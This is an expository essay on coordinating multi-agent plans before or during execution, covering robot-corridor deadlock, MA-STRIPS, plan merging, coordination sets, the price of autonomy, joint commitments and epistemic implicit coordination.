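# Coordinating agents' plans before or during execution: search, flexibility and human involvement

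## The coordination problem and the two times at which it can be solved

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with computing sequences of actions that lead from a present situation to a desired one. Multi-agent planning extends this to groups of agents, where an agent is anything that chooses and carries out actions, such as a robot, a program or a person. When several agents share a goal but each decides for itself what to do, they face the coordination problem of making their decisions fit together. They can work on it before anyone acts (plan time) or while they are acting and can watch one another (run time).

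Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Durfee's textbook chapter *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning* distinguishes coherence, wanting to work together, from competence, knowing how to do so. Durfee remarks that anyone who has played in an orchestra knows that coherence does not guarantee competence. The work discussed here mostly assumes coherence and focuses on competence.

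### Two robots in a corridor

*Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) uses an example small enough to work through by hand. Three cells, v1, v2 and v3, form a row, and a fourth cell, v4, branches off v2.

```
v1 --- v2 --- v3
       |
       v4
```

Robot S starts at v1 and must reach v3. Robot C starts at v3 and must reach v2. One robot moves at a time, always into an empty neighbouring cell. Both robots see the whole corridor and know both destinations. In a harder version, discussed later, each robot is unsure where the other is going.

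C is standing on S's destination, and the only way in or out of v3 is through v2. So one robot has to step aside for the other. Only two plans do the job without passing through the same arrangement twice:

| Move | Five-move plan | Seven-move plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C: v3 to v2 | S: v1 to v2 |
| 2 | C: v2 to v4 | S: v2 to v4 |
| 3 | S: v1 to v2 | C: v3 to v2 |
| 4 | S: v2 to v3 | C: v2 to v1 |
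| 5 | C: v4 to v2 | S: v4 to v2 |
| 6 | | S: v2 to v3 |
| 7 | | C: v1 to v2 |

Either plan, carried out in full, takes both robots where they need to go. Problems arise when each robot chooses a plan without consulting the other. Suppose C chooses the five-move plan, which starts with C entering v2, and S chooses the seven-move plan, which starts with S entering v2. Only one robot fits in v2, so if C gets there first, S can no longer follow its plan. S can still recover by replanning, that is, by computing a new plan from the current situation, and it may well arrive at the rest of the five-move plan.

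If the plans are swapped, C has the seven-move plan and waits for S to open, while S has the five-move plan and waits for C. Neither agent acts, and planners call this failure deadlock.

Neither robot has made a mistake, but their plans conflict when combined. The same problem can arise without corridors. *Plan Coordination for Durative Tasks* (Steenhuisen and Witteveen, 2007) gives an example that has only jobs and an order between them. One agent has jobs 1 and 4, and another has jobs 2 and 3. Job 1 must come before job 2, and job 3 before job 4. The first agent decides to do job 4 before job 1, and the second decides to do job 2 before job 3. Neither choice violates any constraint on the agent's own jobs. Combined with the required order, however, these choices put job 1 before 2, 2 before 3, 3 before 4, and 4 before 1, so no job can start.

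### States, plans and policies

A state describes the relevant facts at one moment. In the corridor, a state consists of the positions of robots S and C, which can occupy the four cells in twelve ways. An action changes one state into another. It has a precondition, which must hold before an agent can take it (the next cell is empty), and an effect (the robot is now in that cell). The goal is the set of states the agents are trying to reach, which here contains just one of the twelve.

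A plan is then a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father whose daughter's birthday present is waiting at the post office. His plan is to go to the post office, pick up the present, go home and wrap it. The order matters because he must pick up the present before he can wrap it. Let s₀ be the initial state, and let γ(s, a) be the state that results from taking action a in state s, undefined if the precondition of a does not hold in s. A sequence a₁, …, aₙ is a plan if γ(… γ(γ(s₀, a₁), a₂) …, aₙ) is defined and is a goal state.

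Bolander then adds a second post office and leaves the father unsure which of the two has the parcel. A policy now suits the father better than a fixed sequence of actions, because it gives an action for each situation he might find himself in. If the parcel is at the office he is in, he picks it up; if not, he goes to the other office. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) requires that the agent be able to take the action the policy prescribes, and that the policy prescribe the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. A policy is strong if every possible way of carrying it out reaches the goal.

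The example of the two post offices also shows how plan time differs from run time. *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (Bolander and Andersen, 2011) distinguishes what an agent cannot tell apart while planning from what it will still be unable to tell apart while carrying out the plan. At home, the father does not know where the parcel is, but he knows that he will find out. An agent knows more at run time than at plan time, and a planner can count on this in advance. This also applies to what an agent knows about its partners. Before the start, S cannot know whether C will move first, but after one move it can see whether C did.

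Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, describe cooperative planning as several agents, none of them self-interested, working together on a joint plan for a common goal. Both corridor plans list moves for both robots, but a plan only becomes joint when both robots follow it. If S computes the seven-move plan and C doesn't have it, it is only S's plan for the two of them. Bolander and colleagues (2018) show that agents are sure to reach the goal if they all follow the same strong policy, but may not if each follows its own strong policy.

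Finally, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) define this through possible worlds in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*. An agent knows a fact if it holds in every world the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The fact is common knowledge if it holds in every world reachable from the actual one by a chain of steps, each between two worlds that some agent in the group cannot tell apart. Agents can fail to coordinate when they lack common knowledge, even if the agent that has to act knows the relevant fact. Suppose C knows that S is bound for v3, but S is not sure that C knows. As far as S knows, C might move into v2, its own destination, and stay there for good. S therefore cannot count on C to clear the way, although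 C has everything it needs to do so.

### When, who, and whether anyone talks

Discussions of coordination often conflate three questions: when the agents make their plans fit together, who computes the plans, and whether the agents communicate. Bolander and colleagues, for example, treat one agent planning for everybody as equivalent to the agents settling on a common plan beforehand. This is harmless in their proofs, since everyone ends up with the same policy either way. The difference matters more outside the proofs, because a central planner puts the agents' privacy and autonomy at risk in a way that an agreement among equals need not. *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems* (de Weerdt and Clement, 2009) lists both among the reasons for agents to plan for themselves.

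Two robots that compute their own plans and share a radio can coordinate at plan time or at run time, with no change to the planners or the radio. At plan time, they compare plans before either moves, notice that both need v2, and settle on the five-move plan. At run time, they set off without comparing plans and use the radio only when they meet head-on.

When coordination happens at plan time, a dispatcher can work out the five moves and send each robot its share, or the robots can draft their own plans and merge them. Durfee adds an often overlooked case, in which several planners produce a single plan. In one machining system, a geometry specialist puts the features of a part in order, a general planner turns that order into cutting operations, and a fixture specialist checks that the machine can hold the part at every step. A central planner can also coordinate during execution, as when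 a dispatcher watches the corridor through a camera and issues one move at a time.

If each robot plans for itself and adjusts during execution, C might announce that it is heading for v4, or S might infer this by watching C go there. Robots can also coordinate without messages before execution. If the builder gave both robots the rule that a robot standing on another's destination moves first, C would move first, and the robots would follow the five-move plan. De Weerdt and Clement call such conventions social laws. Their example is driving on the right, which nearly everyone does, so drivers have almost nothing to arrange with oncoming traffic.

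Agents that never agree on a plan may still communicate a good deal. Engesser and colleagues treat telling someone a fact as an ordinary action that an agent can include in its plan, but their agents do not use binding communication. In the lecture slides *Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2015) rules out negotiation, commitments and requests, and has every agent compute plans for all the agents.

The terms "plan-time coordination" and "run-time coordination" specify only when coordination happens. Plan-time coordination makes the agents' plans fit together before execution starts, while run-time coordination makes their actions fit together during execution, by observing and adjusting.

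### The phases of multi-agent planning

De Weerdt and Clement divide the process into five phases, in which agents receive goals, refine them into subtasks, schedule the subtasks, communicate their choices to find and resolve conflicts, and execute. Refining and scheduling together make up planning in the ordinary sense. The fourth phase, communication, matters most here because its position varies. Social laws put it before planning. Plan merging, in which agents first plan alone and then reconcile the results, puts it after planning. Some systems interleave it with planning, and agents can also postpone it until execution, as robots do when they unexpectedly run into each other on their planned routes. Coordination is plan-time when this phase comes before execution and run-time when it merges with execution.

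According to Steenhuisen and Witteveen, the right time to coordinate depends on how tightly the tasks are coupled. Tasks are loosely coupled if they can be assigned so that no agent's work depends on another's, as when rescuers search different parts of a city. Once these tasks are assigned, the agents need no further coordination. In moderately coupled tasks, some of one agent's work must wait for another's, as in patient scheduling, and they call for coordination before or during planning. Tightly coupled tasks have additional timing constraints, as when several firefighters must attack a blaze from different sides at once or two people must lift a patient onto a bed together. These tasks need coordination during planning, scheduling and execution.

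The corridor looks moderately coupled, because S cannot pass until C is out of the way but no two moves have to happen at the same time. This scheme therefore calls for coordination in advance. Yet Nebel and colleagues let their robots plan separately and replan when their plans conflict, and under suitable conditions the robots still reach their destinations. I think the two positions are compatible only because Steenhuisen and Witteveen want agents that never have to revise a plan, while Nebel and colleagues accept frequent revision.

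Recent work on language-model agents also separates planning from execution and runs into the same difficulty. *Work Agents* (2026) assigns planning and coordination to one component, which outputs a plan, and execution to another. But in its example of an office report that is being revised, the agent has to find out during execution who owns the revised data. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) states that teams of such agents typically cannot verify at the planning stage whether a plan is feasible in realistic settings. If so, coordination during planning can make the agents' plans consistent with each other and still leave open whether those plans will work in practice.

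### Where the distinction came from

The coordination problem grew out of distributed problem solving, which *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving* (Durfee, Lesser and Corkill) describes as the study of how a loosely coupled network of problem solvers can tackle problems that none of them could solve alone.

Corkill's Distributed NOAH of 1979, an early planner of this kind, coordinates agents both before and during execution. Two agents have to stack block A on B and B on C. Each takes one half of the goal and keeps a placeholder for the other's plan. When one agent learns that the other plans to cover B, which it still needs to move, it asks the other to wait for permission. The agents agree on the wait during planning, and the permission arrives during execution. Torreño and colleagues note that the planners had to exchange a great deal of information and that the system handled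 lost messages badly.

Partial Global Planning, which Durfee and Lesser developed in the following decade, moved much more of the coordination to run time. Its agents exchange outlines of their plans, look for ways to help one another or avoid duplicate work, and keep revising their plans while they act, so the team may never settle on a stable set. Durfee considers this acceptable where a group can tolerate some uncoordinated activity and recover from it, but unsuitable for air-traffic control, where guarantees have to come first.

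By 1999 there was enough of this work for *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (desJardins, Durfee and colleagues, 1999) to give it a name. Continual planning interleaves planning with execution and replans when the situation changes or an action fails. In distributed continual planning, several agents, including human planners, share the work. According to Torreño and colleagues, the survey also divided the field into cooperative distributed planning, where agents build or carry out a plan together, and negotiated distributed planning, where agents with local objectives coordinate their actions in a shared environment. This division concerns what the agents are trying to achieve together, and either kind of group can coordinate before or during execution.

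### Search, flexibility and people

An example from Durfee shows why neither side has settled the matter. Two delivery robots shuttle between two rooms, and the shortest route for both leads through the same door. They can permanently assign the door to one robot and send the other the long way round. They then never need to coordinate again, but the second robot makes its detour even when the door is free. They can also take turns, with one waiting until the other has finished its delivery, or only until it has cleared the door. Or both can move at once, with one stopping just short of the door to let the other through. This last arrangement wastes the least time, but it takes the most work to plan and leaves the least room for error, because the robots pass so close together that a small deviation causes a collision. Durfee concludes that the trade-off between simple long-term arrangements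 and responsive run-time ones depends on the domain.

Comparing the approaches across domains requires three measures: difficulty of search, flexibility and human involvement. Difficulty of search is the amount of computation the agents need to find compatible decisions, both at the start and when replanning. Flexibility is how much delay, failure or new information the agents can absorb before they have to start again.

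The remaining measure is human involvement, meaning what an approach demands of the people in the team. A dispatcher can send a robot seven moves and expect it to carry out all of them, but a person in the same corridor may not have read the plan or agreed to it, and may see a better way past. Bolander and colleagues expect coordination without prior agreement to be most useful in teams that include people, particularly when giving detailed instructions would be a nuisance for the human.

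## Agreeing before execution: joint plans, commitments and rules set in advance

To make their plans fit together before execution, agents can search jointly for one plan, plan separately and reconcile the results, or accept restrictions in advance that make any plans they choose compatible. These methods differ in how much the agents have to tell each other and how much freedom they keep. They don't explain why an agent should stick to its part once execution starts. Theories of commitment address that question.

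### Searching for one joint plan

Agents that search for a joint plan without a central planner need a description of the problem that separates what concerns the group from what concerns only one agent. Brafman and Domshlak's *From One to Many* provides one called MA-STRIPS, which extends the single-agent planning language STRIPS. According to Torreño and colleagues, most cooperative planners now use some version of it.

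An MA-STRIPS problem has a finite set P of atoms (facts that are either true or false), a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, an initial state I and a goal G. Both I and G are sets of atoms. Each action a has a set pre(a) of preconditions, a set add(a) of atoms it makes true and a set del(a) of atoms it makes false. Taking action a in state S leads to the state (S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

An atom is private to an agent if no other agent's actions depend on it or change it. An action is private if all the atoms in its three sets are private to the agent, and public otherwise.

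Torreño and colleagues give the example of a factory that needs a package of raw materials from a neighbouring region. One transport agency can take the package to a storage depot on the border, and a second can take it from there to the factory. Driving is a private action because each truck's location matters only to its own agency. Unloading the package at the depot and picking it up there are public actions because whether the package is at the depot matters to both agencies.

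Brafman and Domshlak call the points in a plan where an agent takes a public action its coordination points, and their method settles these first. Each agent proposes a list of pairs (a, t), where a is a public action and t an abstract time at which the agent commits to taking it. In the factory example, the proposals might combine like this:

| Time | Agent | Public action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agency | Unload the package at the depot |
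| 2 | Second agency | Load the package at the depot |
| 3 | Second agency | Unload the package at the factory |
| 4 | Factory | Make the product |

The combination must pass two tests. First, every public precondition must hold from the start or result from an earlier action, and no agent may undo it before it is needed. Loading at time 2 passes the first test because the first agency delivers the package at time 1 and no other truck takes it in between. Second, each agent must be able to fill the gaps between its public actions with private ones. The first agency, for instance, has to find a route that collects the package and reaches the depot. If it can't, the agents discard this combination and try another.

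The agents therefore exchange only their public actions and when they offer to take them, so the second agency never learns which roads the first truck uses. In another common design, each agent searches forward with its own actions. Whenever it uses a public action, it sends the others the resulting state with the private part disguised.

This division helps most when agents do a lot of private work between coordination points. Brafman and Domshlak prove a bound on planning time that grows only polynomially with the number of agents if their coupling stays fixed. The division suits the corridor with robots S and C poorly. Every move requires an empty cell and then fills it, which affects the other robot, so every action is public and neither robot has anything to plan alone.

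### Merging plans made separately

To show how separate plans can conflict, Yadati Narasimha (2013), in *Coordinating Autonomous Planning and Scheduling*, uses an example from the oil trade. A drilling rig sends out crude oil and needs diesel in return. A truck runs between the rig and a port, and a ship runs between that port and another one. The truck and the ship belong to different companies, and each has two jobs:

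| Label | Job |
|---|---|
| TC | The truck takes crude to the ship |
| TD | The truck takes diesel from the ship to the rig |
| SC | The ship carries crude to the other port |
| SD | The ship brings diesel from the other port |

The notation x ≺ y means that job x must be finished before job y can start. The truck must deliver the crude before the ship can carry it, so TC ≺ SC. The ship must deliver the diesel before the truck can collect it, so SD ≺ TD. Otherwise, each company can choose the order of its own jobs.

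Suppose the truck company decides to do diesel first, TD ≺ TC, and the shipping company decides to do crude first, SC ≺ SD. To merge the plans, a coordinator draws an arrow for each of the four relations and looks for a cycle:

TD → TC → SC → SD → TD

This is the same deadlock as in the four-job example that Steenhuisen and Witteveen use, with cargoes in place of numbers. The coordinator can remove it by replacing TD ≺ TC with the ordering constraint TC ≺ TD, which gives:

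TC → SC → SD → TD

The truck now takes the crude to port, the ship carries it away and returns with diesel, and the truck takes the diesel to the rig. Reversing the order of the ship's tasks would also have worked. A computer can easily find the cycle, but the cycle does not show which company should change its plan.

When agents cooperate, one can act as coordinator, propose a change and expect the others to accept it. Companies with their own interests may want payment for accepting a change. Yadati Narasimha describes an auction in which the owner of the overall task asks each agent what it would charge to accept an extra constraint. Agents can also negotiate over whole plans and shares of the profit. Auctions and negotiations both keep more information private than cooperative merging does, but either can end in disagreement, leaving no coordinated plan.

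A change that repairs one conflict may cause others. If the truck company has promised to work for another customer that afternoon, moving the crude delivery can disrupt a plan unrelated to the rig. If the agents can't find an acceptable change when merging their plans, they have to repair the plans more extensively or start again.

The coordinator can synchronise agents without rewriting their plans. Jennings's *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that Georgeff built in 1983. Its coordinator collected finished plans, grouped the actions that could interfere with one another into critical regions, and inserted messages to synchronise the agents there. With two robots and one doorway, for example, a message might signal that the doorway is clear. The coordinator decides before execution where the robots must wait, and the robots exchange the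 signals during execution.

Merging can also reduce the cost of plans that don't conflict. *Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning with an Application in Logistics* (Valk, de Weerdt and Witteveen, 2004) describes a polynomial-time algorithm that does this through resource exchanges between agents that have already planned independently. The agents can stop the algorithm early and still have a usable result.

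### Adding constraints before anyone plans

The truck and the ship could have avoided their conflict if the owner of the task had told the truck company, before anyone planned, that TC must come before TD. The ship could then have taken its cargoes in either order without causing a cycle, and neither company would have had to see the other's plan. This approach is called coordination by design. In the full version of Yadati Narasimha's example, which has eight transport companies, five such constraints are enough, and three companies remain free to choose their own order.

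The plan coordination problem is to coordinate the agents with as few of these constraints as possible. In the version that Yadati Narasimha adopts from Valk, n agents divide a set of tasks, with agent i taking the tasks Tᵢ, and there is a precedence relation ≺ on all the tasks. Each agent may order its tasks in any way that respects the constraints between them. A coordination set Δ adds constraints, each between two tasks of the same agent, so that no orderings the agents then choose can produce a cycle when combined with the constraints between agents. The formal question is whether there is such a Δ with at most K constraints.

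For the truck and the ship, {TC ≺ TD} and {SD ≺ SC} are each a coordination set. The set {SC ≺ SD} is not, because the truck company could still choose TD ≺ TC and complete the cycle.

Checking a proposed coordination set is hard in general. It requires ruling out a cycle in every combination of plans. A single combination with a cycle refutes the set, and the cycle is quick to verify once that combination is given. Problems whose negative answers have such quickly checkable evidence belong to the class co-NP, and Valk proved that this one is co-NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in the class.

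Finding a smallest set is harder still. Scharpff (2010) explains in *Solving the Plan Coordination Problem* that it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy classifies problems by how "there is" and "for all" alternate in the question. The first level includes NP, where the question is whether there is a solution that a computer can check quickly. In Σ₂ᵖ, the question is whether there is a choice (here, Δ) that works for all possible responses (here, the plans the agents may make). Steenhuisen and Witteveen note that the problem becomes NP-complete if the number of agents has a fixed limit.

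These are worst-case results, and small instances can still be solvable. Scharpff measures an instance's size by its number of open planning choices, counting only pairs of tasks that belong to the same agent and are both linked to other agents' tasks. The truck and the ship have one open choice each. Scharpff's exact solver solved almost all instances with up to 50 open choices within an hour. That might be enough for a few companies planning a regular route, but not for a large supply chain.

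Depth partitioning is a much faster option for designers who can accept more constraints than necessary. It assigns each task a depth, the length of the longest chain of tasks that must precede it. Every agent must then do its tasks in order of depth, but can choose the order of tasks with equal depth. A cycle between agents would have to include steps from one agent's task to another's. Those steps always increase depth and no step decreases it, so no cycle can form.

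In the oil example, TC and SD have depth 0, while SC and TD have depth 1. Depth partitioning therefore requires both TC ≺ TD and SD ≺ SC, although either one alone would be enough. *Plan coordination mechanisms and the price of autonomy* (2008) reports that an algorithm for the plan coordination problem can come close to the best result on some classes of instances and do very badly on others.

Social laws, such as driving on the right, avoid even this computation because the same rule applies in every situation. *Coordination for Agents with Freedom of Choice* (Pijper, 2010) contrasts them with constraints tailored to each agent. Yadati Narasimha tries a law that forbids agents to be idle while they have a task they could start. It prevents deadlock whenever no task has both a predecessor and a successor. In the oil example, it makes the truck start with crude and the ship with diesel, so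 both companies lose their choice. It also restricts agents when no cycle was possible.

When timing matters, an ordering without cycles is not enough. The truck might be scheduled to leave the port with diesel before the ship has delivered any, even though both companies agree on the order of the jobs. Yadati Narasimha addresses this by giving each job a time window. The truck must start its first trip between midnight and 1:00 a.m., the trip takes two hours, and the ship must leave between 3:00 and 4:00 a.m. The shipping company can move its departure from 3:00 to 3:30 without telling anyone, but not to 4:30. For tasks that must happen simultaneously, Steenhuisen and Witteveen's agents can still plan independently, but they must exchange information afterwards to fix the exact time.

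### The price of autonomy

Constraints that let agents plan alone can rule out the cheapest joint plan. The price of autonomy measures this loss as a ratio:

price of autonomy = cost of the result when agents plan for themselves under the constraints ÷ cost of the best joint plan

A price of 1 means that planning separately costs nothing extra.

Suppose each truck journey between the rig and the port costs 1 and each sea crossing costs 4, whether the vehicle is loaded or empty. The truck starts at the rig and the ship at the port. In the best joint plan, the truck delivers crude and waits, the ship takes it across and returns with diesel, and the truck drives the diesel back to the rig. The two truck journeys and two crossings cost 2 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 10 in total.

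Now suppose the coordination set is {TC ≺ TD}. The truck company does crude first, as it would have done anyway. If the shipping company picks its own cheapest order, it also does crude first. The total is again 10, so the price of autonomy is 1.

With {SD ≺ SC}, the ship must fetch diesel before it carries any crude. It crosses empty, returns with diesel and crosses again with crude, which makes three crossings at a cost of 12. The truck still needs two journeys, so the total is 14, and the price of autonomy is 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4.

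Both sets contain a single constraint, the minimum possible, but one makes the operation 40% more expensive. They are still equally good solutions to the plan coordination problem, which minimizes only the number of constraints, regardless of cost. Scharpff acknowledges a related weakness, that the smallest set does not necessarily leave the agents the most freedom. A designer who knows the costs should therefore compare coordination sets by cost as well as size, though this makes an already difficult problem harder.

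### Commitments and conventions

In all these methods, each agent relies on the others to do their part. Jennings defines a commitment as a pledge to follow a course of action, and a convention as a policy for deciding when to reconsider a commitment. Jennings's central hypothesis is that every coordination mechanism can ultimately be reduced to commitments and conventions.

Commitments make agents predictable. Someone who has promised to play cricket tomorrow has set aside the time and energy for it, and teammates can count on that. But agents should not keep a commitment regardless of what changes. In Jennings's example, the player learns that a new garage will give a Ferrari to its first customer tomorrow, and may reasonably reconsider playing.

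A convention specifies when an agent should reconsider a commitment and what it should do then. In one convention, which Jennings bases on work by Cohen and Levesque, an agent drops its commitment if it believes that it has achieved the goal, that the goal is unattainable, or that its reason for pursuing the goal no longer holds. This convention does not require the agent to tell anyone that it has dropped the commitment.

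Social conventions add rules about whom to inform. Jennings gives one designed for limited communication. An agent that has achieved its goal informs all agents with related goals. If it gives up the goal, it informs agents whose own goals depend on it. If there is capacity to spare, it also informs agents that would have benefited from the goal but don't depend on it. Telling every agent about every change would overload the communication channel and distract agents with news they don't need.

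Jennings also recommends sharing commitments in only as much detail as others need to plan around them. MA-STRIPS offers a precise way to decide how much detail that is. For example, the second transport agency needs to know when the package will reach the depot, but the first agency can change its route without breaking a commitment.

To support the hypothesis, Jennings redescribes several existing methods in terms of commitments. An agent that takes on the role of diagnosing high-voltage faults in an electricity network makes a broad, long-term commitment, while adopting a joint plan means making many specific, short-term ones. Partial global planning falls between these. Social laws also involve commitments, because each programmer is committed to building an agent that obeys them.

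Social laws also show how broadly "commitment" can be defined. If obeying a built-in rule counts as a commitment, so does almost any predictable behaviour, and the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute. Implicit coordination is a better test because Bolander's version explicitly excludes commitments between agents. Either it is a counterexample to the hypothesis, or "commitment" has to include a mere tendency to plan sensibly towards a shared goal.

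The narrower claim, that commitment adds something beyond matching plans, is easier to defend. Jennings borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain in a park, everyone runs to the only tree that offers shelter. On another day, a group of dancers runs to the same tree because their choreography brings them together there. The movements look the same to an observer, but only the dancers are coordinating.

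Suppose both robots in the corridor have the five-move plan and each knows that the other has it. S still has little reason to expect C to leave v2, C's own destination, after reaching it, unless C has committed to the joint goal. Jennings similarly argues that when a goal requires every agent's part, doing only one part usually achieves nothing, so it is rational for an agent to start only if it believes the others will do theirs.

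### When one agent learns that its part is impossible

Suppose C moves into v2 and discovers that its steering has failed, so it can't turn into v4. S can see C in v2 but can't tell whether it is broken or just slow. Under the individual convention, C may drop its commitment because the goal is now unattainable, and it doesn't have to tell S. S then waits at v1 indefinitely for C to move.

The theory of joint intentions, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out in 1991, prevents this through its definition of joint commitment. The definition relies on mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that the belief may be false. Members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it and that they all want to. They must also remain committed until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth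 pursuing.

Until then, each member has what Cohen and Levesque call a weak goal. Normally this means working towards the team's goal, but a member that privately concludes the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless must instead aim to make that conclusion mutually believed. C can therefore stop trying to reach v4, but it must tell S why. Once the two mutually believe the goal is impossible, their joint commitment ends and they can do something else, such as call a technician.

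Cohen and Levesque contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following the rules of the road, but they owe one another no explanation when they turn off. A driver who leaves a convoy without telling the others has let them down.

Jennings turns this duty into the "basic joint action convention". A member must tell the whole team if its commitment to the goal changes, or its commitment to pursuing the goal with this team. The second requirement covers an agent that still wants the goal but decides to pursue it alone. Its former teammates need to know because it no longer considers how its actions affect them. A member that learns of another's departure must also work out whether the joint commitment is still viable.

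If messages can get lost, agents cannot reach the full mutual belief that the theory requires. C cannot be sure that its warning arrived. S can acknowledge it, but then S cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and no finite number of further messages resolves this. Practical systems have to use a weaker condition, such as one acknowledged message.

SharedPlans, the theory that Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus developed in the 1990s, focuses more on the structure of the plan. A group with a complete SharedPlan has a recipe, a set of actions that its members mutually believe will together achieve the goal. For each action, some member or subgroup must intend to do it and be able to. Grosz and Kraus also distinguish intending *to* act from intending *that* something happen. C intends to move to v4. S cannot make that move for C, but it can intend that C succeed. S must then stay out of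 C's way, and it also has a reason to help.

A SharedPlan can also be partial. The group may begin with an incomplete recipe as long as its members are committed to working out the rest together. This is closer to how people usually cooperate than a joint plan that lists every move. It also makes planning and execution harder to separate, since a group can commit to a goal in advance and leave some of the planning until later.

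The two theories are most useful in different versions of the steering failure. If nothing can move C, S mainly needs to find out, and joint intentions make telling S part of being committed. If a third robot could tow C into v4, the goal is still possible and only C's way of contributing has failed. SharedPlans describe this case more precisely because they treat the failure as a gap in the recipe, which members who still intend the group to succeed have reason to fill. However, Grosz and Kraus have to derive the duty to communicate from those intentions, while Cohen and Levesque build it into the definition of commitment.

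### Communication, information and trust

| Method | Communication | Shared information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed search | Repeated exchanges during planning | The goal, the public facts and the proposed public actions | Agents report their public actions honestly and carry them out |
| Plan merging | Finished or partial plans, then proposed changes | The order of tasks, at least where plans may conflict | Agents accept changes, or honour a deal to do so |
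| Coordination by design | One set of constraints before planning | The designer knows the tasks and their dependencies; agents keep their plans private | Agents respect the constraints and complete their tasks |
| Social laws | None once agents know the law | The law itself | Everyone obeys it |
| Joint commitments | A message whenever a member's commitment changes | The goal, the membership of the team and the convention | Members report what they privately learn |

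Scharpff recommends choosing a method by how far the agents are willing to collaborate. Agents that will discuss their choices can build a plan together. Those that don't want to discuss everything but will accept changes can plan alone and let someone else resolve the conflicts. Agents that can do neither need constraints set before they plan. Steenhuisen and Witteveen add that this last method still works if communication breaks down. An agent can replan its own part or take on extra work without consulting anyone, provided it stays within the constraints.

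Coordination by design guarantees only that the agents' plans won't conflict, so the agents still need to trust each other to carry them out. If the truck company goes bankrupt before its first trip, it has violated no ordering constraint, but the ship is still waiting in port for crude. The companies therefore need a convention for announcing that one of them has stopped work, even though they may never need to see each other's plans.

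## Planning so that others can continue without an agreement

An agent can plan for a whole group without asking the others to accept the plan. It works out everyone's steps, checks in advance that each partner will be able to tell what to do when its turn comes, and carries out only its own steps. Engesser and colleagues call the result an implicitly coordinated plan. The agents plan before they act but coordinate their actions during execution, so this is run-time coordination. Because the agents have made no commitments to each other, each needs its own reason for every step it takes.

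### Anne, Bob and the key

Bob would like to borrow Anne's apartment while she is on holiday, and Anne is happy to lend it. Their shared goal is that Bob can get in when he arrives. Anne first thinks of this plan:

1. Anne puts the key under the doormat.
2. Bob takes the key from under the mat.
3. Bob opens the door with it.

This plan is valid in the ordinary sense, because each step makes the next one possible and Bob ends up inside. But Bob will arrive not knowing where the key is. Anne can foresee this if she looks at the situation from his side, and she then adds a phone call after the first step to tell him that the key is under the mat.

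On the call, Anne tells Bob only one fact and leaves him to work out that he should lift the mat and unlock the door. She can rely on him to do it because he wants to get in and will know how, so she doesn't need him to promise.

### Possible worlds and the perspective shift

A planner can detect the fault in Anne's first plan only if its states record what each agent knows as well as the physical facts. In Bolander's example of the parcel and the two post offices, suppose the father goes to the first post office, finds nothing and comes home. He now knows that the parcel is at the second post office, but a state that lists only positions is the same as before he set out, because he is home again and the parcel has not moved.

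Dynamic epistemic logic, a logic of how actions change what agents know, has richer states. A state contains several possible worlds, each a full description of the facts. It also specifies which worlds each agent cannot tell apart and marks one or more worlds as candidates for the actual one.

Take the moment after Anne has left the key and gone. Two worlds are enough:

| World | Where the key is | Status |
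|---|---|---|
| w | Under the mat | Actual |
| v | Not under the mat | Possible as far as Bob can tell |

Anne can tell w from v but Bob cannot, so only Anne knows that the key is under the mat. She also knows that Bob doesn't know, because w is the only world she considers possible, and Bob is unsure in w.

From outside, we mark only w. To get Bob's view of the state, we also mark every world that he cannot tell apart from w, which adds v. This is the perspective shift, and an agent can make several in a row. When Anne plans a step for Bob, she starts from her own view of the state and then shifts to Bob's view within it, so she reasons from what she knows about his knowledge.

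Actions have a similar structure. An action consists of one or more events, each with a precondition and an effect, and the model specifies which events each agent can tell apart. When Bob reaches under the mat, one of two things can happen:

| Event | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| e | The key is under the mat | Bob has the key |
| f | The key is not under the mat | Nothing changes |

To compute the new state, the planner pairs each world with each event whose precondition holds there. This gives two new worlds, (w, e), where Bob has the key, and (v, f), where he doesn't. An agent can tell two new worlds apart if it could tell apart either the old worlds or the events. Bob could not tell w from v, but he can feel which event has occurred, so he can tell the new worlds apart. Anne is away and does not see which event occurs, but she knows that Bob has the key because she already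 knew that it was under the mat.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

This literature also uses "plan-time" and "run-time" for two kinds of uncertainty. Without Anne's call, Bob has run-time uncertainty about whether there is a key under the mat, because he cannot tell even at the door. Like the father with the parcel, he has plan-time uncertainty about whether reaching under the mat will get him the key, because he can't predict the outcome but knows he will find out.

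The model represents both kinds of uncertainty as two marked worlds. The uncertainty is run-time if the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart and plan-time if it can.

The terms "plan-time uncertainty" and "run-time uncertainty" don't describe when agents coordinate. A team that agrees on every step in advance is coordinating at plan time, but it can still have plan-time uncertainty about a coin toss in the middle of the plan. Anne's phone call counts as run-time coordination because it takes place during execution and Bob decides what to do after hearing it, not because it removes his run-time uncertainty.

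### The definition as a formula

Let `((a)) φ` mean that an action a is applicable and is certain to lead to a state where φ is true. An action is applicable if, in every marked world, at least one of its possible events can occur. Let `K_i` mean "the owner of the i-th action knows that", where the owner is the agent that carries it out. The two kinds of plan then differ as follows:

```
Ordinary plan:                 ((a1)) ((a2)) ... ((an)) goal
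Implicitly coordinated plan:   K_1 ((a1)) K_2 ((a2)) ... K_n ((an)) goal
```

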